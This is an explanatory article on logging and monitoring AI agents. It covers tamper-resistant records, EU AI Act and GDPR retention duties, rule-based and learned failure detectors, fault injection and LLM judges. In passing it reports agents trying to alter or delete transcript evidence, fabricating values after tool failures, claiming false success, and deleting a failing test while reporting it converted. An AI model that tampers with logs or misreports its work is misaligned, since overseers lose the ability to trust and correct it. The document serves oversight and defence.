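A second writer is useful only if the agent can't go around it or change its record. Brömme cites an investigation of a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents tried to alter or delete evidence in their transcripts. Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also gave the harness a separate database account so it couldn't write entries in the second writer's name.

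Such confinement is harder for a production agent that needs many tools and websites. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which code it is running (*remote attestation*). An auditor could then check that nobody had modified the gateway, although a stolen attestation key would defeat the check.

If the same company runs the harness and the second writer, it could still alter both records. This rarely matters to a team debugging its own agent, but in a dispute with a customer, it helps to have a copy that the company doesn't control. Dai and colleagues retrieved such copies from the model provider for all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched their ledger exactly. For two other harnesses, which received streamed replies, the provider returned copies of only 73% of calls.

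Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing a second system to record every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing its records with the agent's log. For the shop, this means matching each refund in the log with one in the payment system. That comparison would miss the double refund, because the log correctly records the one payment the agent made. To find it, the shop also has to check the payment system's total for order 1182 against the price.

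## Legal duties, retention periods and personal data

An accountant checking a shop's quarterly payments may find a double refund months after the agent's run. By then the shop may have deleted the agent's log to save space or protect its customers' privacy, so it can no longer compare the log with the payment system. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping the logs of some AI systems. Data protection law can require earlier deletion, because a full log often contains a lot about the people the agent dealt with.

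### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classifies as *high-risk*, and they fall on the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both the provider and the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
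| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12*, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

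The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 uses nearly the same wording for providers, according to the annotated copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

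Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If a deployer rents an agent, the provider may hold the trace, and a third company may hold the tool server's log. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to obtain the tool server's logs, although suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt.

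### When the duties start

The duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring
- *2 August 2028* for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

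None of the changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) alters Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale and in use without meeting the logging requirements. Companies often change an agent's model, prompt or tools, so how long it stays exempt will depend largely on which of these changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

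The rules for products may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Articles 12 and 19 in those cases. Machinery has moved to its own regulation, which must reflect the AI Act's logging requirements by August 2028.

### When an agent is covered

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine.

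The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside these uses. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that could count as credit assessment, and the logging duties could then apply. A provider whose system works in a listed area may still conclude that the system is not high-risk, but the authorities can challenge that conclusion.

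An agent inside a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The amended Act excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

### What the Act leaves open

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, Article 12 gives the purposes of logging but no required fields. It doesn't mention tool arguments, tool results or protection against later edits.

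Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Suppose the refund agent were high-risk and the shop recorded its six spans without content. The text would support the shop's argument that it had recorded events automatically, as the Article requires. It would also support a regulator's reply that these records don't help anyone identify a risk, since they show neither the empty list nor the amount paid.

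*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reads the Article more strictly, arguing that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is insufficient where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many failures there come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. No court has to follow this interpretation, but it is a good reason to log approvals and handoffs as well as tool calls.

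### Where the standards stand

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the missing detail. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but no such standard exists yet for logging.

Two draft standards are meant to work together. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is intended to connect such technical work to the Act. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that neither document was finished. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still labels the German version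 a final draft. The European draft is at an earlier stage. It entered enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026 and is listed as not harmonised, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a draft about agent identity and permissions. Yue Zhao and colleagues examined version 00, which was current in September 2026. That version requires tamper-evident audit records that let someone reconstruct what an agent did and what it was authorized to do. These requirements bind only software that implements the draft and create no legal duty.

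The draft sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action the agent requested but, as Yue Zhao and colleagues note, not the arguments that determine its effect. A record of the refund run could therefore meet the minimum by listing the request for `issue_refund` without the order number or the 240 euros. An auditor couldn't then check whether the agent had looked up the same order before paying. Guidance from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does recommend recording such arguments. They would allow that check, but the record still wouldn't show that the lookup had timed out.

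### Why full capture conflicts with data protection

An investigator would want every prompt and tool result. In the refund run, these could include the customer's name, address, complaint and purchase history. An agent that runs shell commands may also print passwords or access keys, which end up in the log.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data deleted. Data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, as the Act's amended Article 2 states.

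One system can be subject to both kinds of duty. If police use AI to search recorded images for a particular person already suspected of a crime, they need a log of the input that led to a match. They also need authorization for the search, which they may request up to 48 hours afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

It is unclear under the Act whether an agent's recorded prompts and tool results belong to the log that a company must keep for six months. If they do, a company needs a basis in other law, such as the GDPR, to delete them sooner.

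There are four common ways to limit the personal data in a log, and a company can combine them:

| Choice | What the company keeps | What a later investigator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking before storage | Content with personal details and secrets replaced | The masked values, even if one of them caused the failure |
| Separate encrypted payloads | Metadata in the log, and content under its own key | The content, once the company destroys the key |
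| Tiered access | Everything, but few people may read the content | Time, and the ability to search content across runs |
| Short retention of content | Content for weeks, metadata for months or years | The content, if the failure comes to light late |

### Masking before storage

A masking program looks for patterns such as card numbers and email addresses and replaces them with labels before the harness stores the record. The empty list in the refund run would stay in the record because it contains nothing to mask.

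Replacing personal data with generic labels can hide other failures. If the agent sends one customer's refund confirmation to another customer and the log shows both addresses as `[EMAIL]`, the message looks correct. The harness can instead use a secret key to turn each address into a code that is always the same for that address. An investigator who sees `email-4f1` in the order and `email-9c2` in the message knows that the addresses differ without learning either one. These codes usually still count as personal data, because the company can link them back to people.

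Pattern matching also makes mistakes. It may miss a name in the middle of a complaint, or mask an order number that looks like a phone number. The harness should always mask passwords and access keys, because no investigator needs a working one. A code can show which key the agent used.

In a hash-chained log, masking has to happen before the harness calculates the hash, because masking an entry afterwards would look like tampering.

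### Encrypted payloads and key destruction

Deleting old content from a hash-chained log would also break the chain. Encrypting the content separately avoids this. For the payment in the refund run, it could work as follows, again with made-up, shortened hashes:

1. The harness creates a random key for the run and uses it to encrypt the arguments and result of `issue_refund`.
2. It saves the encrypted payload in a separate store and calculates the payload's hash, `7be1`.
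3. It writes a log entry with the tool name, the time, the key's ID and `7be1`, but without the order number or amount. It hashes this entry together with the previous entry's hash and gets `d206`.
4. If the customer later asks for deletion, the shop destroys the key.

Nobody can read the payload now. The log entry hasn't changed and still contains `7be1`, so an auditor who recalculates its hash gets `d206` as before. The chain would still verify if the shop deleted the encrypted payload too, since the chain depends only on the payload's hash.

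That hash has to be computed from the encrypted payload, not the original text. Order numbers and refund amounts have relatively few possible values, so if the log held a hash of the original text, someone could try every combination until one matched and recover the deleted content.

Destroying a key is most useful when copies of the payload sit in backups or write-once storage, where deletion is slow or impossible. The keys must stay out of those backups, or the shop could restore them. For 100,000 runs a day over 180 days, 18 million 32-byte keys take up only about 580 megabytes.

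The shop also has to find every copy of the content. Each call to the model repeats the earlier conversation, so the refund result appears again in later inputs. A readable copy in a trace viewer would remain after the shop destroyed the key. The shop has fewer copies to track if its harness stores each message once.

The authorization service in *aiAuthZ* encrypts messages, arguments and results under a master key. When it receives a deletion request, it clears the encrypted payloads but keeps the log rows. Destroying a master key would make every customer's data unreadable, so a company that wants to delete data by destroying keys needs a separate key for each run or customer. Even then, it can't delete only one customer's data from a payload that mentions two.

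After the shop destroys the key, an investigator can still tell that the agent called `issue_refund` 7.94 seconds into the run, but not which order the refund was for or how much it was. Because destroying a key hides these details, someone could also do it to conceal a failure. The shop should therefore record each destruction as a new entry in the chain, with the time, the reason and the person who ordered it.

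### Tiered access

With tiered access, most engineers see only metadata such as tool names, times and error types. A few people can open the content of a particular run after giving a reason, and the system records each access. This preserves the most evidence, but the company still holds all the personal data. It must delete that data when the law requires, and an intruder who gets past the access controls can read everything.

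An engineer who suspects that the lookup tool is hiding timeouts would want to search all runs for empty results followed by a payment, but can't without access to the content. The harness can solve this by counting the results of each lookup and saving the count as metadata.

### Short retention of content

Suppose the shop keeps content for 30 days and metadata for a year. If someone discovers the double refund after a week, an investigator can still find the empty list. After two months, only the metadata would remain, showing a lookup that took 5.01 seconds, followed by a refund.

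Retention limits affect slow failures most. The backup failure that Wu documented went unnoticed for 60 days. Under a 30-day limit, the content from the first month would have been deleted by then, including any record of how the failure began.

The harness can save a few facts as metadata before the content expires, such as whether the lookup completed, how many refunds it found and which version of the wrapper ran. These reveal little about the customer. In the refund run, "lookup completed: no" would show that the agent had paid without a valid check, and the payment system would still hold the amounts. But the team has to choose these facts in advance, and a failure that nobody anticipated may not show up in them.

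When a complaint arrives or a check flags a run, the shop can suspend deletion for that run. The amending regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance, and fine them if they don't. The office mainly supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A retention order can't recover content that has already expired or whose key no longer exists.

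## Automatic checks that flag a silent failure

A log helps only if someone finds the bad run before its logged content is deleted. Nobody can read 100,000 runs a day, so a program has to pick out the suspicious ones. The simplest programs apply fixed rules, such as "refunds on an order must not exceed its price". If a team can't write a rule in advance, it can train a program on past runs to flag unusual ones.

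### How often agents build on a bad result

Checks matter most when agents don't notice the problem themselves. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value it couldn't have known or gave a false reason for withholding one.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
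| --- | --- |
| A server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
| Marked "ok", value blacked out | 45.3% |
| Marked "ok", value garbled | 23.3% |
| Marked "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Marked "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Marked "ok", empty | 8.1% |
| Marked "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Partial results did more harm in another experiment. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs in which a file, database or web request was set to fail. The agents gave a confident wrong answer in 17.3% of all runs, but in 38.3% of runs where the tool was set to return only part of the data. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750.

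The two results are compatible. Sethi and colleagues' model needed a single value and could detect that it was missing, whereas half a table looks like a complete, shorter table. The empty list in the refund run also looks complete, because it can mean that nobody has refunded the order. The 8.1% for empty results therefore probably understates the risk for lookups like this one.

### Which rules catch the refund run

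In the refund run, a lookup timed out, its wrapper returned an empty list, and the agent refunded order 1182 a second time. The table applies seven possible rules to that run.

| Rule | What the program tests | Refund run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Did the lookup return a list of refunds? | Pass: an empty list is valid |
| Age | Is the data recent enough? | No verdict: an empty list has no date |
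| Repetition | Did the agent keep making the same call? | Pass: one call per tool |
| Order of calls | Did the agent look up the same order before paying? | Pass |
| Completion | Did that lookup finish? | Flag, if the wrapper records this |
| Agent's claim | Does the payment system show the refund the agent announced? | Pass: the agent did pay it |
| Refund total | Do the refunds exceed the order's price? | Flag: 480 euros on a 240-euro order |

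Only two of the seven checks flag the run. One needs a field that the original wrapper doesn't record, and the other needs data from the payment system.

### Checking each result

A format check tests whether each result has a form that its tool can return. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a format check that raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy agent runs. It flagged 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted a tool's content, nearly always within one step. A format check can't detect a wrong number that is in the right format.

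The age of data is easy to check if the tool returns a timestamp for it. Empty results are harder to check because the program needs a way to determine whether they are plausible. A team could have its harness regularly look up a test order that is known to have a refund. An empty list for that order would show that the tool is failing, though these tests could miss an occasional timeout.

Result checks can also raise false alarms. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email tasks, corrects an earlier claim that every attempt by Claude Sonnet to move a batch of messages had failed. The checking program had treated a list named "failed" in each result as an error, even though the list was empty.

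Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, depending on whether it got what it needed. A program can search for this line, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The method would work badly for the refund agent because the instruction counts every empty result as a failure. If nine in ten orders have no earlier refund, the agent would report nine in ten successful lookups as failed.

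### Limits on repeated calls

A limit on identical calls stops the simplest loops but misses most retries. After Kraishan injected faults, agents called one tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but repeated the same arguments in only 0.8% to 1.8%. A limit that applies whatever the arguments would catch more retries, but it would also flag an agent that needs to read ten files.

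*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well rules of this kind predict failure in 2,500 coding-agent runs. The best rule flags at least ten searches or file reads with no edit or test in between. It fired in 56.1% of failed runs, but also in 41.1% of successful ones. By those figures, a flagged run had a 34% chance of having failed, compared with 27% for all runs. Such a rule can help a team decide which runs to read first, but it makes a poor alarm because most of the runs it flags succeeded.

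Thresholds also need checking for each kind of task. On a harder set of coding tasks, the same rule fired in 65% of all runs instead of 45%.

### Required calls and their order

A team can list the calls that a task requires and flag any run that lacks one. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such rules for an agent that extracts values from technical datasheets. They caught all 50 planted failures and raised no false alarms on 207 good runs. However, the test created those failures by withholding exactly the tools the rules looked for, so the rules were bound to catch them. An agent that used the right tools on the wrong document would pass, so a rule for the refund agent has to compare order numbers as well as tool names.

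### Comparing the claim with the outside system

An *outcome check* tests the agent's final claim against what changed, regardless of how the agent worked. If the agent says "I have refunded 686 dollars", the check finds the matching record in the payment system and compares the amounts. This would expose the false successes that Advani found in customer-service runs.

Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as shopping and music. Its agents record their own verdict in a database field, so no one has to interpret their wording. Agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a verdict. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better.

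The refund run passes that comparison, so the shop also needs the rule about refund totals. A short database query can apply it to every order:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id, o.price, SUM(r.amount) AS refunded
FROM orders o JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY o.order_id, o.price
HAVING SUM(r.amount) > o.price;
```

The query returns order 1182, with a price of 240 and refunds totaling 480. It doesn't use the agent log, so it works even when the log is incomplete. If the payment tool added each new refund to the earlier ones and compared the total with the order's price before paying, it would prevent the second refund instead of reporting it afterward.

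Outcome checks are useful after explicit errors too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that an error response doesn't prove the operation failed. In its tests, agents that checked the outside system before retrying caused far fewer duplicate actions than agents that simply retried.

### Checking an answer against the tool results

Even if there is no outside record to compare an agent's report with, a program can check the report against the tool results the agent received. Kaynar and colleagues used two such checks. One looks for the report's main figures in the tool results and flags the report if none appears. The other recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved.

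These checks, combined with a language model that advised the agent after errors, reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. With partial data, the rate fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. The checks helped less there because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

Checking each run against a list of required calls can close part of this gap. Dubey's program caught 60% of failures by recalculating the totals that agents reported, and 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every necessary call. Neither check raised a false alarm on 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after studying failures from the same set of runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. There, recalculating totals caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again without false alarms. The tasks had a known list of necessary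 calls, which open-ended research tasks lack.

A flag can also help repair the run. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. Simply retrying fixed 16% of them, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Giving it the check's detailed findings, which often included the correct total, fixed only 36%.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

Every rule so far requires someone to anticipate the failure. *Anomaly detection* instead describes each run with numbers, called *features*, and flags runs whose numbers are unusual. For the refund run, the features might be three model calls, two tool calls, no errors and a total time of 9.82 seconds. A refund run that worked would have the same counts and probably a shorter time.

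In November 2025, Pathak and colleagues tested this on two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that does research and writing. They calculated 16 features from each trace, including the number of steps, the tools used, the time taken and the tokens consumed.

Of the eight methods compared, *XGBoost* was the most accurate on both systems. It combines many small decision trees and learns from runs that people have labeled normal or anomalous. Among the methods that learn only from normal runs, *support vector data description* (SVDD) was the most accurate. It draws a boundary around those runs and flags whatever falls outside.

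| | Stock-market system | Research and writing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal runs | 1,804 | 321 |
| Anomalous runs | 2,921 | 573 |
| XGBoost accuracy | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD accuracy | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of calling every run anomalous | 62% | 64% |

Pathak and colleagues report 4,275 runs in the larger dataset, but its two classes add up to 4,725. The larger number is probably right because it matches the reported accuracy of 98.03%. They tested on 15% of the runs, which would be 709 of 4,725. XGBoost missed 13 anomalies, and its precision implies one false alarm. Those 14 mistakes in 709 runs give the reported accuracy, while 14 mistakes in 15% of 4,275 runs would give 97.8%.

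The accuracy says less about silent failures than it seems to, because of how the researchers defined an anomaly. They labeled a run anomalous if it met any of three conditions:

- It called any agent or tool more than once.
- A span had an error status.
- It departed from the path that an expert expected for that request.

The features almost directly show whether a run meets the first condition. They include the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so a model can detect a repeat by comparing the two. These counts were among the most influential features. The condition also labels harmless runs as anomalous, such as one that fetches the prices of two shares with the same tool.

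An error status is an explicit signal, so the second condition does not identify silent failures. It applied to 1,245 of the 2,921 anomalous runs in the stock-market system.

XGBoost missed anomalies that included short runs that drifted from the expected path without a repeat or an error. Pathak and colleagues call the missed runs strong examples of silent failure. The refund run used each tool once, in the expected order and without an error, so their labels would class it as normal, and failing to flag it wouldn't count as a miss.

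### Measuring a detector by its ranking

Accuracy also depends on how common failures are. If 1% of runs fail, a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often use the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

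For example, suppose two failed runs have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs have 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The failed run has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many detectors on 376 runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, and 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench. The best AUC was 0.850 on SWE-Gym and 0.665 on tau-bench. The 0.850 came from one lucky set of random starting values for a neural network whose score varied widely from one set to another. The best detector trained on labeled runs was more stable and scored 0.828.

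Run length can inflate such a score. Failed runs in the SWE-Gym collection tend to be shorter, so a detector can rank runs fairly well by counting steps, without any evidence of what went wrong. In Shu and colleagues' coding runs, failed runs tended to be longer, so a detector that had learned from SWE-Gym to treat short runs as failures could rank them backwards.

To control for length, researchers first predict failure from length and event counts alone, then measure how much the AUC improves when they add other features. Zhao and colleagues added features describing which earlier results each step relied on. They made the first prediction in two ways, with a *linear* version that assumes the risk of failure always rises or always falls with length, and a *flexible* version that lets the risk follow a curve.

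| Collection | Gain over linear version | Gain over flexible version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | +0.147 | −0.005 |
| tau-bench | +0.046 | +0.045 |

On SWE-Gym, the large gain disappears once the length-based prediction is good enough. On tau-bench, a small gain remains, but from a low starting point. Teams testing a detector on their own runs should make the same comparison, since counting steps takes much less work than analyzing dependencies.

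A good AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either, because a team still has to choose how many runs to flag. Advani trained a simple classifier on the wording of agents' closing messages. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. About 7% of those runs were false successes. If only one in 2,000 were, a classifier with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would flag about 150 runs for every false success it caught. The classifier also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

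### Raising an alarm during a run

A detector that waits for the end of a run can't prevent errors during it, such as a second refund. Dubey built a monitor that scores each step as it happens, in under a millisecond and without calling a language model. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, including its text, tools and duration. The difference between the prediction and the actual step is called the *surprise*.

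One surprising step is often harmless, so the monitor adds up the surprise over time with a method called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − allowance)

The allowance covers ordinary variation and keeps the total near zero in a healthy run. Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 3, and a fault raises the surprise to 1.5 at every later step. Starting from zero, the total then grows by 1 per step and sets off the alarm at the fourth step after the fault. If the run ends before that step, the alarm doesn't sound.

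This is why detection improves when more steps follow the fault. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler detector that judges each step separately, using 1,002 runs with injected faults:

| Steps after the fault | Extra faults the monitor detected |
| --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Many failures leave too little time for a detector to flag them. In a public collection of agent runs that Dubey also tested, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the fault, and neither detector caught any of those. The refund run has only two model calls after the empty list, and the payment comes between them.

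The monitor also has to be trained on runs of the system it will watch. After training on one model's runs, it did no better than chance on another's (AUC 0.53) and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. Retraining it on the second model's runs raised the AUC to 0.89. Dubey acknowledges that even a well-trained monitor can't detect a plausible wrong value from a run's telemetry alone. In Dubey's comparison with the rule-based checks, the monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, while the rules wrongly flagged none.

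CatchBench also includes an early-warning test. On tau-bench, no detector reached an AUC of 0.70 at any point in the run. On SWE-Gym, some did after a quarter of the run, but the test cuts each run at 25% of its final length. A detector could therefore calculate the full length of the run from the number of steps so far, which a live monitor couldn't do.

### Testing the checks with planted faults

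A dashboard that shows no alarms may mean that nothing is failing or that the checks don't work. Engineers can find out which by using *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a known fault in a test system and seeing whether an alarm follows.

The shop could test its refund agent in four steps:

1. Create a test order that already has a refund, and delay the payment system's reply to the lookup by more than five seconds.
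2. Confirm from the payment system's log that the delay happened.
3. Run the agent and record which checks raise an alarm, and whether they do so before the payment.
4. Repeat the test without the delay to count false alarms.

The shop's test has to inject the delay behind the wrapper that hides real timeouts. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that injects faults where OpenTelemetry spans begin and end. Its timeout fault raises an error at the tool call. If the shop used that fault, the agent would receive an explicit error and the test would go well, but the wrapper would never have run. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) similarly argues for examining the whole chain of agent, wrapper, interface and tool together.

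The second step matters because planted faults often don't take effect. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the agent never made the targeted call in 118 of 2,100 runs. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Without a check, a team could count such runs as failures that its monitoring missed.

Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool marks each affected span with the type of fault, which helps engineers compare a faulty run with a normal one. They have to remove the marks before testing a detector, because it could otherwise identify the fault from the marks alone.

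In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took that precaution in a test with ten types of fault. They injected each type 25 times across five multi-agent systems and compared each trace with a fault-free run of the same task to confirm that the fault had left evidence. They then asked five language models to identify the fault from the trace alone. The best model's first answer was right in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for a random guess.

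The results varied greatly by type. The table counts a fault as found if it was among a model's top three answers.

| Planted fault | Found, out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Tool returns an explicit error | 23 to 25 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | 0 to 11 |
| Tool's output is corrupted | 0 to 5 |
| A safety check lets a forbidden request through | 0 or 1 |

Showing the models a fault-free run of the same task helped with slow tools and oversized outputs, because the models could compare times and lengths. It didn't help with corrupted outputs. It also didn't help with the bypassed safety check, because a forbidden request that passes looks like a permitted one unless the reader knows the policy.

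Teams should therefore report planted-fault results separately for each fault type, because an overall detection rate would depend mostly on how many explicit errors they included. It also helps if someone other than whoever wrote the checks chooses the faults, ideally from past incidents, so that success isn't built in as it was in the datasheet test.

A handful of tests of each failure type isn't enough to show that a check is reliable. If a check catches 20 out of 20 planted timeouts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A check with that miss rate has about a 5% chance (0.86<sup>20</sup>) of catching 20 in a row.

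## Reading run logs with people and language models

The checks in the previous section test what a program can count or compare, such as calls, amounts and times. Some failed runs pass all of these checks, and only a reader who understands what the user wanted can see the problem.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) describes a real session in which a coding agent had to update a project's tests. It failed to convert one, so it deleted that test and reported the tests as converted. The code compiled and passed its style checks. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions the deletion, so the log contains the evidence. A rule that compares the number of tests before and after would catch this, but someone has to think of that rule first.

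Other failures are hard to write rules for. Suppose a customer keeps arguing until the agent grants a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The refund in the payment system matches the one the agent announced and doesn't exceed the order's price. Recognizing the failure requires understanding both the policy and the conversation.

People can read run logs, but they are slow at it, so teams give much of the reading to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that labels each log against written criteria.

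### From a question to a label

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend a fixed procedure in place of open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?". It comes down to six steps:

1. *Choose a question.* The purpose decides which mistakes matter most. A team looking for deleted databases will find few cases and can check each one by hand, so it can accept false alarms in order to miss less. A team estimating how common a behavior is has to keep both false alarms and misses low.
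2. *Read samples.* This shows what the behavior looks like and whether the logs contain enough to judge it. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke its instructions if the log omits them.
3. *Write criteria.* The result is a *rubric*, a set of conditions that a log must meet to receive a label.
4. *Apply an LLM judge* to all the logs.
5. *Validate the labels.* People label some logs that nobody used while writing the rubric, and the team compares the two sets of labels. Without such *held-out* logs, the rubric may work only on the examples that shaped it.
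6. *Relate labels to outcomes.* If nearly all the cheating happens in runs that failed anyway, it hasn't inflated the agent's score.

### Faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tried the procedure on the 50 airline tasks of tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They wanted to know how often the task, rather than the agent, caused a failure. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those where stronger agents did relatively badly.

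Under the researchers' rubric, a failure counts as the task's fault only if the agent followed the written policy, reasonably did what the customer asked, and still received a failing grade because of a flaw in the task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked every task themselves.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

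When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. Both percentages equal about ten tasks, out of 50 before the removal and 25 after, so the agents had reliably completed almost none of the faulty tasks.

Removing any group of tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average, so the result depends on whether the faults are real. Most of them probably are, since a team at Amazon had separately found faults in 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25.

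| Reader | Tasks flagged | Also among the researchers' 25 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that a reader flags. The judges' recall looks excellent but may be overstated, because the researchers did their own check after the judges had produced a list. The researchers confirmed no fault that both judges had missed, but such a fault would have been easier for them to miss too.

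The logs also showed failures that were not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar reliability scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

Kirgis and colleagues ran their judges in *Docent*, a tool from the research organization Transluce, where Zhang works. A user gives Docent a rubric, and its language models search thousands of logs and return the matching runs, with passages from each log as evidence.

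*Inspect Scout* is an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Developers use it to write *scanners*, which search every log for one pattern and can use an LLM judge. It works directly with logs from Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations.

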